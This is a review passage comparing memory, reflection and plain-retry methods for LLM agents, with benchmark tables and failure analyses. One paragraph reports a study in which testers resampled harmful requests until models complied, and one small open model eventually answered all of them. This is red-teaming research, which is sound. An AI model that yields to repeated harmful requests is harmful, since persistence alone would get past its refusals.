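*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) introduces DualPM, a method that keeps lessons from failures and lessons from successes in separate lists, so the researchers can switch each list on or off. They tested it on TRAJECT-Bench, where each request combines several small jobs that usually need three to ten tools. The agent can't see the tools at first and has to find them by keyword search.

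Tasks arrive in blocks of 20. After each block, GPT-5.5 reflects on every trajectory and writes up to two lessons of each kind. It can draw both kinds from one trajectory, since a failed attempt usually contains some steps that worked. It then merges the new lessons into two lists of at most ten lessons each, which the agent sees throughout the next block. The researchers ran four sequences of 200 tasks, each imitating a different user, such as a student or a bargain hunter. They excluded the first block of each sequence, when the agent had no memory, which left 720 attempts per condition.

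| Lessons shown | Right tools found | Correct tool calls | Turns per task | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| Both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures made the agent search more widely for tools, and lessons from successes shortened its work. In one task, a teacher wanted a fact about the number 42, links to learning resources on diversity, and a quotable definition of "excellent". Without memory, the agent made one broad search, found only a dictionary, and invented the links. With both lists of lessons, it searched separately for each item and found all three tools.

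All three kinds of memory gave significantly more correct answers than no memory, but the differences among the three were not significant. Out of 720 answers, failure lessons added about 21 correct ones, success lessons about 30, and both together about 37. The agent with both lists had up to twice as many lessons to read, so some of its small lead may come from having more lessons. A list of 20 success lessons would have been a fairer comparison.

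The benchmark also made failures unusually easy to diagnose. A tool returned an error message unless the agent's call matched the reference solution, so the model writing the lessons had a record of which calls had failed. With only one verdict on the whole attempt, the failure lessons would probably have been worse. Memory also increased price-weighted token use per task, from about 70,000 without memory to 132,000 with success lessons and 162,000 with both success and failure lessons, including the tokens used to write the lessons.

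Failure lessons don't always make an agent do more. In a second benchmark, one of DualPM's failure lessons was to stop rechecking a file operation after the tool had confirmed it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of a lesson's source from the effect of its advice.

### Counting the tasks that memory breaks

Average accuracy can hide damage. On PlanCraft, a benchmark of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, an agent with ExpeL's rules solved 16 of the 75 tasks it had failed without memory, but it failed 16 of the 125 it had solved. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, therefore measure the two effects separately. They run the agent three times on each task without memory, and set B = 1 if it succeeds at least twice and B = 0 otherwise. If M is the outcome of a run with memory, then

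gain = Pr(M = 1 | B = 0)

regression = Pr(M = 0 | B = 1).

Some regression would occur even with an empty memory. Suppose an agent solves a task 80% of the time. It will probably succeed in at least two of three runs, so the task counts as solved, but the next run still has a 20% chance of failing. To measure this effect, Lee and colleagues ran the agent three more times without memory and compared the results with the original runs. In this *rerun baseline*, the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it had previously solved. So a memory method with a regression rate of 10% may be harmless, and one with a much lower rate has probably made the agent more reliable.

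Their own method, WikiTrace, keeps the evidence for each lesson. A model reads each training run, labeled as a success or failure, and writes an explanation of the outcome and up to three lessons. Each lesson links to the explanation and the full trajectory, and the software never merges or deletes lessons. On a new task, the agent sees all the lessons. It is instructed to open the source run whenever an action fails, or when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run.

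Lee and colleagues tested WikiTrace on eight test sets drawn from ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, PlanCraft, AppWorld and the retail part of τ³-bench. Each benchmark had between 38 and 54 training tasks. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attempted each test task three times per method. For comparison, another agent received WikiTrace's lessons without the source runs or the instructions to consult them. They also tested three earlier methods, ExpeL, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), the last of which turns successful runs into step-by-step workflows.

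| Memory | Average score | Gain above the rerun baseline | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 0 points | 9.7% |
| Three earlier methods | 80.3 to 81.7 | 7 to 14 points | About the same as with no memory, or higher |
| WikiTrace's lessons alone | 87.0 | 27 points | 6.5% |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 35 points | 4.5% |

WikiTrace scored highest on all eight test sets. The gain figures are less certain than they look because each is an average over test sets, some of which had very few failed tasks to recover (ten in ALFWorld and six in the retail benchmark). The earlier methods also ran under restrictions. ExpeL, for example, normally compares a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, but here it had only one attempt at each and learned from successes alone. Giving the earlier methods three or nine passes over the training runs did not close the gap.

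It isn't clear how much of WikiTrace's 3.2-point lead over an agent given only its lessons comes from reading the source runs, because WikiTrace's agent was also told to question the lessons. On the three text-based benchmarks, it did better than the lessons-only agent even in runs where it never opened a source, and it reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons in those runs. Some of the benefit may come from telling the agent to be selective about lessons, which takes almost no extra compute.

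The lead was 1.6 to 4.7 points larger in runs where the agent opened a source. It was also larger when the source changed the agent's plan (8.3 points) than when the source confirmed the plan or went unused (4.4 points). These comparisons are only suggestive because the agent chose when to open a source.

### Why lessons make agents fail

Lee and colleagues also examined 355 failures with memory on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without it. A model judge compared each failed run with a successful no-memory run of the same task, found the first turn where they differed, and looked for a stored item that explained the difference.

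| Method | Wrong item | Sound item, wrong task | Item misused | Better item ignored | No link to memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | 31 | 5 | 11 | 2 | 52 | 101 |
| ReasoningBank | 15 | 8 | 13 | 1 | 41 | 78 |
| AWM | 2 | 11 | 13 | 6 | 36 | 68 |
| WikiTrace's lessons alone | 15 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 24 | 62 |
| WikiTrace | 7 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 46 |
| All | 70 | 41 | 45 | 28 | 171 | 355 |

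The judge traced 52% of the failures to a stored item and found no link in the other 48%. The unlinked failures fit the rerun baseline, since an agent sometimes fails a task it usually solves. The judge based these labels on the agent's written reasoning, which may not show what caused the failure.

Learning only from successes did not prevent wrong lessons in this experiment. ExpeL and AWM both learned this way, but wrong lessons caused 31 failures for ExpeL and 2 for AWM. AWM's workflows stay close to steps that worked, while ExpeL's rules generalise from several runs, which gives the model more chances to get their conditions wrong.

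One of ExpeL's rules was that an ALFWorld task involving a lamp is complete once the object is beside the lit lamp, but the agent has to be holding the object. When the agent had to examine a vase, it switched on a lamp beside the vase and stopped. The rule was wrong even for one of the runs used to write it, in which the lamp was on with a pencil beside it for several turns and the episode ended only when the agent picked up the pencil.

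Sound lessons caused failures too. In an AppWorld task, a friend asked the agent's user to order some socks and request payment. The agent did both, but it also sent a confirmation message because of a lesson about answering people who ask for information by text. The benchmark counted the unrequested message as a failure. In another task, the agent had to add all of its user's friends on a payment app. It followed a lesson on searching contacts but ignored one on reading every page of results, so it found only five of the six friends.

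Developers can check for this kind of harm in their own logs by comparing a failed run that used memory with a successful run that didn't, and seeing whether the agent mentions a lesson or follows its steps at the point where the two runs diverge. It isn't enough for a lesson to be about the same subject as the task, and the judge's instructions exclude such lessons.

### Learning from failed runs

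On PlanCraft and ScienceWorld, Lee and colleagues built memories from failed runs alone, successful runs alone, or both. Whether or not the agent had access to the source runs, it scored higher with lessons from failures than with lessons from successes, and highest with both. Lessons from failures may help more because failed runs cover the situations where the agent needs help. The agent probably had fewer failed runs than successful ones to learn from, since it succeeded on most tasks without memory in similar tests.

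In DualPM, by contrast, success lessons led to slightly higher accuracy than failure lessons, though the difference was not significant. A DualPM failure lesson can also come from one bad tool call in a successful attempt, whereas Lee and colleagues sorted lessons by the outcome of the whole run.

Failure lessons were also riskier when the agent couldn't check them. With lessons from failed runs alone and no access to their sources, regression was 9.3% on PlanCraft and 9.4% on ScienceWorld, the highest for any mix of lessons. Access to the sources reduced these rates to 7.1% and 8.9%. The drop on ScienceWorld was only half a percentage point, so linking lessons to their sources doesn't reliably remove the risk.

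In one PlanCraft case, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a valid crafting procedure that another lesson recommended. WikiTrace's agent followed the link to the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. An agent given only the lessons followed the wrong one and failed.

### Copying stored work, including its errors

Some memory stores keep the agent's past outputs as examples instead of written lessons, and agents tend to copy them. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini: one that writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one that plans a car's path, and one that classifies network attacks. The software shows each agent the stored tasks most similar to the new one. The more similar the tasks were, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output.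 The researchers call this *experience-following*, and saw the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

Copying helps when the stored output is right. Starting from a small store of examples, the researchers tried several rules for adding new ones:

| What the system adds to the store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
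| Attempts that a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving every attempt was worse than adding nothing, and clearly worse for two of the agents. The last row simulates a careful human reviewer, so it is closer to an upper limit than to what an unsupervised system would achieve. To confirm that errors were spreading, the researchers replaced the stored outputs in the driving experiment with correct ones but kept the same choice of examples. The agent did better, and the improvement grew over time in the experiments that had saved every attempt or relied on a model's approval.

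In the logs, this harm appears as a new output that closely matches a stored one and repeats its mistake. Measuring the similarity between new and stored outputs can find such cases, but it also flags copies of correct outputs, so someone has to check the results.

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting examples that the agent had used more than a set number of times with an average result below a threshold. When the results came from a check against the correct answers, deletion raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a model judged the results, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, so automatic deletion needs a reliable evaluator.

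Written lessons may be less sensitive to bad judgments, since ReasoningBank did about as well with somewhat less accurate judges.

### Damage from repeated rewriting

A store of lessons can also get worse when everything the model learns from is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few example grids. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without memory, gave the model the correct solutions, and had it update the store after each puzzle. After ten rounds, the model solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote the store in one pass over all the puzzles, it still solved every one.

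They repeated the experiment ten times with a larger set of 33 puzzles. On average, GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% of them without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The first figure is probably a little too high because the researchers chose puzzles that the model could solve without memory. The fall between the first and tenth rounds doesn't have this problem, since the model had a memory in both.

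To find out which part of the update did the damage, they restricted what the model could see or change:

| How the store changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model can rewrite earlier entries | 43.2% |
| The model sees earlier entries but can only add new ones | 50.0% |
| The model can add and delete entries but not edit them | 64.0% |
| The model can only add entries and doesn't see earlier ones | 70.0% |
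| The software keeps the original trajectories | 76.6% |

In the table, forbidding edits gained 6.8 points and then hiding the earlier entries gained another 20, which doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. The main problem seems to have been that old lessons influenced new ones, so an early misunderstanding shaped what the model wrote later.

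More capable models didn't avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control over their own memories for 400 steps. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the puzzles without memory, 80% at its peak with memory and 68% at the end. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28% to 40% and then to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 also declined from its peak, but finished at 48%, above the 40% it scored without memory. Comparing the end with the peak exaggerates the decline, because a peak score is partly luck. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also finished below their scores without memory.

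This doesn't necessarily contradict the Daedalus experiment, where merging the lessons helped, because that merge came only after the model had collected them all. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that one merge over a complete collection can work well, while updating after every few tasks lets errors build up.

Harmful lessons show up in the logs as a score on a fixed set of tasks that rises and then falls as the store is updated. On WebShop, an agent with AWM workflows succeeded 64% of the time when the store was built from 8 examples but only 20% of the time when it was built from 128, the same as with no memory. One workflow had led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying a product, and deleting that workflow raised the success rate.

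Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original trajectories and merging them only when there is a reason to. Agents that could choose whether to keep, delete or merge trajectories mostly kept them, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to merge every time. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 90% of tasks with all the raw trajectories in its prompt, and on 58% to 85% with lessons.

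This is a good default for a small store, but the researchers acknowledge that trajectories pile up without limit and that an agent eventually needs something shorter. Lessons also worked better in some of their tests. On AppWorld, for instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with lessons written by ACE and at most 70% with trajectories.

### Interference between old and new tasks

An old lesson can become useless without anyone editing or deleting it. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) describes how old and new experiences compete for limited prompt space. Suppose the software retrieves the three most similar lessons, and the one the agent needs ranks second. If the agent then learns three lessons about a related kind of task that all score higher, the useful lesson drops to fifth and the software no longer retrieves it. To detect this, a developer has to log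 the rank of every lesson the software considers, including those it leaves out.

Interference also occurs when the agent sees the whole store. Zhang and colleagues had an agent work through 15 kinds of ScienceWorld task in turn, with a store of lessons from either all the tasks so far or only the current one. By the end, the agent with the combined store had scored 203 points less than the other in total, or about 14 points less per task. According to a model judge, the combined store also collected overgeneralised lessons about five times as fast.

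Lessons can do harm when they leave out the conditions under which they apply. In ALFWorld, some tasks require the agent to put an object somewhere, and others require it to clean the object first. A general lesson from the simpler tasks can mislead the agent on the others.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, lessons written separately for each kind of task worked better than lessons written from a mixed collection. In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) group trajectories by underlying workflow and then extract reusable skills from each group. They report that their agents forget less about earlier tasks and transfer more to new ones.

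Some lessons can help with other kinds of tasks. DualPM gave one simulated user's lessons to an agent working for another user with mostly different tasks. Accuracy was 72.0% without memory, 75.0% with the borrowed lessons and 78.0% with lessons from the second user's own tasks. Advice on searching for tools is useful in many settings, so it probably carries over more easily than the steps for a particular job.

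### A robot that returns to stored positions

The most literal copying occurs in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-6 Astra controls simulated robot arms by choosing positions for them to move to. After each training attempt, the model rewrites its notes on what worked, often including coordinates. The notes stay fixed during testing.

Overall, the notes raised the robot's success rate on 510 test attempts from 46.7% to 81.7%. But in 41 of the 93 failures with notes, at least a quarter of the robot's larger movements ended within a centimetre of a stored position. A developer can detect this replay without a model judge by comparing the movements in the log with the coordinates in the notes.

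Replay may not have caused those failures. Of the 41, 27 came from tasks where the objects start in the same place every time, so old coordinates should mostly fit. Successful attempts at those tasks also replayed stored positions, in a median of 76% of their movements. When the robot had to tighten a nut, it relied heavily on stored positions in both its six failures and its 14 successes. The notes contained positions from successful and stalled attempts that were only millimetres apart, and in one failure the robot kept returning to these positions without ever threading the nut.

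Successes can mislead the model too. When the robot had to put pens in a holder, the simulator sometimes reported success during a late adjustment to a pen that already seemed to be in place. The model couldn't tell what had completed the task, but it still recommended such adjustments in its notes. The robot succeeded in 5 of 20 test attempts with the notes and 3 of 20 without them, so the bad advice may have done little harm beyond the missed chance to learn something useful.

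To limit replay, Yao and colleagues tell the model to treat coordinates as evidence about one scene and to check its notes against the current camera images. On tasks with both familiar and new layouts, the robot succeeded 83.1% of the time on layouts seen in training and 87.5% on new ones. In successful attempts on new layouts, a median of only 11% of its movements ended near a stored position, so the model was evidently using the general advice in its notes and finding the objects again.

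## How much trying again achieves with no lesson at all

An agent's results vary from one attempt to the next, so it will sometimes solve a task it usually fails. Retrying failed tasks with no memory of earlier attempts therefore raises the score, and Reflexion and its successors have to beat that higher score to show that their lessons help.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of failing one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of failing T trials in a row is (1 − p)ᵀ. If a reliable evaluator ends the run at the first success, the chance of solving the task within T trials is

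1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

If a model solves a task with probability p = 0.2 on each independent trial, it will solve it within five trials about 67% of the time, compared with about 5% when p = 0.01.

Tasks in a benchmark differ in p, so the expected score is the average of this formula over all the tasks. Putting the average p into the formula gives too high a score. Take a benchmark of two tasks, one the agent always solves and one it never solves. The average p is 0.5, so the formula gives 97% after five trials, but the agent's score stays at 50% however often it retries. Real benchmarks fall somewhere in between. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)ᵀ is 1/(T + 1), so the score is 50% after one trial, 83% after five and 91% after ten.

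Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this against data on 128 maths problems and on 159 harmful requests that testers repeated until a model complied. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt so far had failed fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. Across each set, the share with no success yet fell much more slowly, because a few problems or requests had an extremely low chance of success per attempt. That share was roughly proportional to T⁻ᵇ, where T is the number of attempts and b is a constant. Halving it takes twice as many attempts if b is 1, and four times as many if b is 0.5. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small open model. None of the harmful requests was nearly impossible to get it to answer, so the share it had not yet answered fell faster, and it eventually complied with all of them.

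### HotPotQA questions that stay unsolved

When Bai and colleagues reran the HotPotQA experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the memory-free agent solved 36 of 100 questions on the first trial and 50 within five. If every question had p = 0.36, five trials would have solved 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 89%. A simple mixture of questions fits far better:

| Questions solved by trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
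| Memory-free retry, observed | 36 | 42 | 44 | 47 | 50 |
| If all 100 questions had p = 0.36 | 36 | 59 | 74 | 83 | 89 |
| If 30 had p = 1, 30 had p = 0.2 and 40 had p = 0 | 36 | 41 | 45 | 48 | 50 |

Other mixtures would fit about as well, so the exact groups mean little. But the agent retried the 64 questions it failed at first a total of 231 times and succeeded only 14 times, or about 6%, so most of those questions must have had a very low p. The coding agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests follows the same pattern. It went from 34.4% to 52.9% over five attempts, whereas the same p for every task would predict 88%.

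Even a 6% success rate conflicts with Shinn and colleagues' report of 396 failed retries in a row, since about 24 of those should have succeeded. Shinn and colleagues ran their agents on older models at a temperature of 0.7, while Bai and colleagues don't give the agent's temperature for this rerun. How often an agent repeats the same searches depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature, so anyone who uses a new model has to measure the retry score again.

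### Reflexion against plain retries in six settings

Bai and colleagues' main experiment, published in September 2026, is the most careful comparison of this kind so far. Its main precaution is to run the first trial once and use the result for every method, so that none starts ahead by luck. The methods differ only from the second trial on, and each gets up to six trials in total, with the same limit on actions.

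They tested three inexpensive models, with extended reasoning switched off, on two benchmarks. On WebShop, they used 100 shopping instructions, and each retry repeated the same instruction. MiniWoB is a set of small browser tasks, such as filling in a login form, and they ran ten series of attempts on each of its 64 kinds of task. Each MiniWoB retry brings a fresh version of the task, so a note that records the right password is useless, but a note on how to submit the form may help.

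Besides Reflexion, they adapted ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which normally carry lessons from one task to the next. In the adapted versions, the memory holds lessons only from failures at the current task, and the software wipes it afterwards. The results therefore say little about how well either method does its usual job. The table gives the share of tasks solved, including a scheduler called VEX² that Bai and colleagues designed themselves:

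| Model and benchmark | First trial | Retry | Reflexion | ACE, adapted | Dynamic Cheatsheet, adapted | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniWoB | 75.5% | 87.3% | 88.9% | 89.4% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, MiniWoB | 61.7% | 82.5% | 85.9% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 87.0% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, MiniWoB | 62.3% | 82.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, WebShop | 39% | 45% | 51% | 59% | 46% | 61% |
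| GPT-5.4 nano, WebShop | 28% | 39% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 56% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, WebShop | 33% | 50% | 46% | 45% | 39% | 58% |

On MiniWoB, retrying accounts for most of the improvement. GPT-5.4 nano went from 61.7% to 82.5% by retrying with no memory, and Reflexion's notes added 3.4 points. Reflexion beat retrying alone in four of the six settings, the adapted ACE did so in five, and the adapted Dynamic Cheatsheet did so in two.

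Many of these differences could be luck. Of the 18 comparisons between these three methods and retry, six had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Four were gains, three for ACE and one for Reflexion, and the other two were losses for Dynamic Cheatsheet. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 18. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because they reflect the choice of tasks but not the variation between runs of the same model. Still, Reflexion's 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is too large to dismiss, and it is surprising because Shinn and colleagues had found that reflections did not help there.

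The same notes lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's score by four points, possibly because this model already recovered well without them. On plain retries, it succeeded at 25% of the WebShop instructions it had failed, compared with 10% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 15% for GPT-5.4 nano. A note that commits the agent to one explanation of the failure can do more harm when a fresh attempt has a decent chance of succeeding. Three models are too few to establish this, and MiniWoB doesn't follow the same pattern.

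Individual cases show agents getting stuck in this way. An agent running on GPT-5.4 nano bought the wrong kosher sea salt on its first trial, then bought the same salt on each of the next five with Reflexion's notes in its prompt. In another WebShop case, the memory-free agent happened to choose a different product on its second trial and succeeded, while the Reflexion agent, starting from the same failure, never did. The opposite also happened: the Reflexion agent succeeded on its third trial, and the memory-free agent failed all six.

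Bai and colleagues gave each method the same number of trials, but not the same number of tokens. On WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano, retry used about 21,700 tokens per instruction and Reflexion about 78,500. Retry averaged roughly 5,200 tokens per trial, so with Reflexion's token budget it could have made about 18 more attempts at each of the 61 instructions it had left unsolved. To match Reflexion, it would have needed to solve 16 of them, which requires a success rate of about 1.7% per attempt. Its rate over the first five retries was 3.4%, but the rate should fall as the easier instructions are solved. By this rough estimate, Reflexion's largest gain could disappear if both methods had the same token budget.

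### Hiding the notes at random

In their rerun of the original Reflexion benchmarks, Bai and colleagues also varied how often the agent saw its reflections. The software still wrote a reflection after each failure, but before each new trial it hid all the earlier ones with a fixed probability. The agent had six trials at each of the 134 ALFWorld tasks and five at each of the 100 HotPotQA questions.

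| Chance of hiding the notes | ALFWorld | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (always shown) | 76.1% | 49% |
| 25% | 81.3% | 45% |
| 50% | 77.6% | 49% |
| 75% | 76.1% | 46% |
| 100% (memory-free retry) | 74.6% | 50% |

The HotPotQA results look like noise around 48%. On ALFWorld, hiding the notes a quarter of the time did best, averaging 7.1 points higher than memory-free retry over all six trials, with an interval from 0.9 to 13.3. Of the six differences, this is the only one for which Bai and colleagues report an interval that excludes zero. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for their claim that reflections can reduce success rates.

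On ALFWorld, the agent that could always see its notes reached 76.1% on the third trial and solved no more tasks after that. The memory-free agent was at 67.2% by then, but it kept improving and finished at 74.6%. Reflections therefore help much more when an agent gets three attempts than when it gets six, and an experiment that stopped at the third trial would make them look very good.

The notes did make the agent less likely to repeat a failed attempt exactly. Without them, it repeated an entire failed sequence of actions in 37.6% of its ALFWorld retries and 20.0% of its HotPotQA retries. With them, the rates were 10.9% and 4.9%. None of the 461 exact repeats in the experiment succeeded, as expected, since the same actions in the same environment should give the same result. Some of the notes' benefit may come from getting the agent to do something different, which a higher temperature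 might also do.

Bai and colleagues also emphasise that agents with and without notes solved different tasks. On ALFWorld, the agent that always saw its notes solved 15 tasks that the memory-free agent missed, and missed 13 that the memory-free agent solved. Of the 58 tasks that the shared first trial had failed, the agent with notes recovered 26 and the memory-free agent recovered 24. Two unrelated sets of those sizes would have about 11 tasks in common by chance (26 × 24 / 58), and the agents had 11 in common. Two runs of memory-free retry might have differed as much, but the researchers report no second run to compare.

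On HotPotQA, the two agents recovered 13 and 14 of the 64 failed questions. They had 11 in common, compared with about three expected by chance, so mostly the same questions were solvable with or without notes. Across all five versions of the experiment, 46 of the 64 questions were never answered correctly.

### Dividing up the remaining attempts

VEX² is designed to keep the benefit of the notes without committing every remaining trial to one explanation. After each failure, a model reads the record of all the failed trials and the number of trials left. It writes several alternative plans, divides the remaining trials among them, and chooses one plan for the next trial. The agent sees the full response. If that trial fails, the model repeats the process with one fewer trial left.

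In one WebShop case, an agent had to buy a foundation in the shade MN4 but bought the wrong product in that shade. With five trials left, the model assigned three to a different product for sensitive skin, two to rechecking the options on the first product, and none to repeating the purchase. The agent found MN4 on another product and succeeded on the second trial. After the same first failure, the Reflexion agent tried another product without selecting the shade, then bought the first product four more times.

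VEX² was the only method that beat retry in all six settings, by 1.6 to 6.6 points on MiniWoB and 8 to 17 points on WebShop. The intervals for these gains excluded zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 nano on both benchmarks, but not for GLM-4.7-FlashX. On WebShop with the first two models, it solved every instruction that retry solved, plus 16 more with one model and 17 more with the other. It used fewer tokens there than Reflexion, but 1.6 to 4.1 times as many as retry across the six settings.

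It is less clear why VEX² works. Besides planning alternatives, its model is given the number of remaining trials, full records of what the environment returned, and three worked examples. Any of these could account for part of the gain, and telling the agent not to buy the same salt again might account for a good deal of it. Bai and colleagues designed both the method and the test, so a comparison by another group would also be valuable.

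### Guessing with a perfect checker

Well before 2026, researchers had reason to suspect that plain retries produced much of the gain. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 problems for which software can check any proposed answer without error. The problems were the Game of 24, graph colouring (choosing colours for linked points so that no two neighbours match), Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks) and Mystery Blocksworld (the same planning problems with the words disguised).

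In one setup, GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds, and its prompt contained every earlier answer along with feedback from the checker. The checker either reported only that the answer was wrong, described its first error, or listed all its errors. In the other, GPT-4 saw only the original problem each time, and the checker stopped it at the first correct answer.

| Problems solved, out of 100 | One attempt | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
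|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

In three of the four sets, 25 fresh attempts did better than either kind of feedback. Fresh attempts also take fewer tokens because their prompts stay the same length. When each prompt includes a growing history, the total number of tokens grows with the square of the number of rounds. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker.

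Blocksworld is an exception, and the paper's conclusion understates it. GPT-4 reached 87 when told the first error in its plan, but only 72 with 25 fresh attempts. A list of all errors worked about as well as the first error alone, at 83. This is probably because the first error identifies an action that the rules don't allow, and GPT-4 knew enough about stacking blocks to repair it. The same feedback didn't help in the disguised version, where GPT-4 presumably understood the rules less well. This is some evidence that precise, correct feedback can beat fresh attempts when the model can act on it. But the feedback came from a program that is always right, which is a much better source than a model's account of its own failure.

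The results again show that p varies widely between graphs. If every graph had a 16% chance of a correct colouring, 15 fresh attempts would have solved 93 of them instead of 40.

### Retries at equal cost

*Are Retrials All You Need?* (Potamitis and Arora, 2025) compared four methods on the same dollar budget, letting each retry its failed problems until the money ran out. Two were simple prompts, one asking directly for an answer and the other for step-by-step reasoning. The other two were Reflexion and Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning and scores them along the way. The paper tested the methods with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B on the Game of 24, HumanEval and HotPotQA.

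Step-by-step reasoning with plain retries was the most cost-effective method overall, and it solved 94% of the Game of 24 puzzles. When Potamitis and Arora varied the temperature for GPT-4o-mini on these puzzles, the success rate rose with each increase in temperature, and at a temperature of 1 the model solved all of them with half the budget. This is consistent with the wasted repeats in Bai and colleagues' experiment. Retries at a low temperature are therefore probably a weaker baseline than necessary for evaluating memory methods.

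Their budget was fairly small, and they expect Reflexion and Tree of Thoughts to overtake the simple prompts on HumanEval with more money. They also acknowledge that retrying requires a way to check answers. In the Game of 24, anyone can work out whether an expression equals 24. HotPotQA has no such check, so the retries there relied on the answer key.

For programming, the most useful comparison is in *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024). Reflexion's own experiments left out an agent that writes a fresh program on each attempt and submits the first one that passes its tests. *AI Agents That Matter* tested three simple versions of that agent on HumanEval. The first called GPT-4 up to five times at temperature 0. The second, called warming, raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5 over the attempts. The third started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one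 after each failure. All three used the example tests in the problem description, which a real programmer would also have, and not the hidden tests that determine the score.

"AI Agents That Matter" compared these agents with Reflexion, a debugging agent called LDB, and LATS, which searches through alternative programs. Each agent ran five times. The warming agent's accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best complex agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. On this benchmark, reflection added little or nothing beyond filtered retries, so Reflexion's rise from 80% to 91% on HumanEval is poor evidence that its notes help.

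Models now solve so much of HumanEval that methods can hardly differ in score. Kapoor and colleagues say that planning and reflection may still help on harder programming tasks, such as real software issues. In a large codebase, a model that starts over also has to find the relevant files again, so a note from its last attempt could save a lot of work even if it contains no diagnosis of the failure.

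### When the evaluator is unreliable or missing

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the evaluator never accepts a wrong answer. To see what happens otherwise, let p be the chance that a trial produces a right answer that the evaluator accepts, and q the chance that it produces a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts. The run ends at the first accepted answer, which is right with probability p/(p + q). The chance of ending with a right answer within T trials is therefore

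p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᵀ].

This can't exceed p/(p + q), however large T is. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.05, the ceiling is 80%. On a harder task with p = 0.02 and the same q, it is 29%. Most later retries are on hard tasks, so the answers they produce are the least likely to be correct.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the limit on what retries can achieve in programming. They sampled hundreds of programs per HumanEval problem from several models, kept those that passed the ordinary tests, and ran them through a much more thorough set. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their passing programs were faulty.

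Stroebl and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for each faulty program that got through. The best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even though they treated computing as free. For a weak model with a high penalty, the best number could be zero, meaning it was better not to submit a program at all.

If there are no tests, the model can judge its own answers, but it may reject correct ones as well as accept wrong ones. In Stechly and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings. When it checked its own answers, it kept replacing good ones with worse ones, and its score fell from 16% to 2%.

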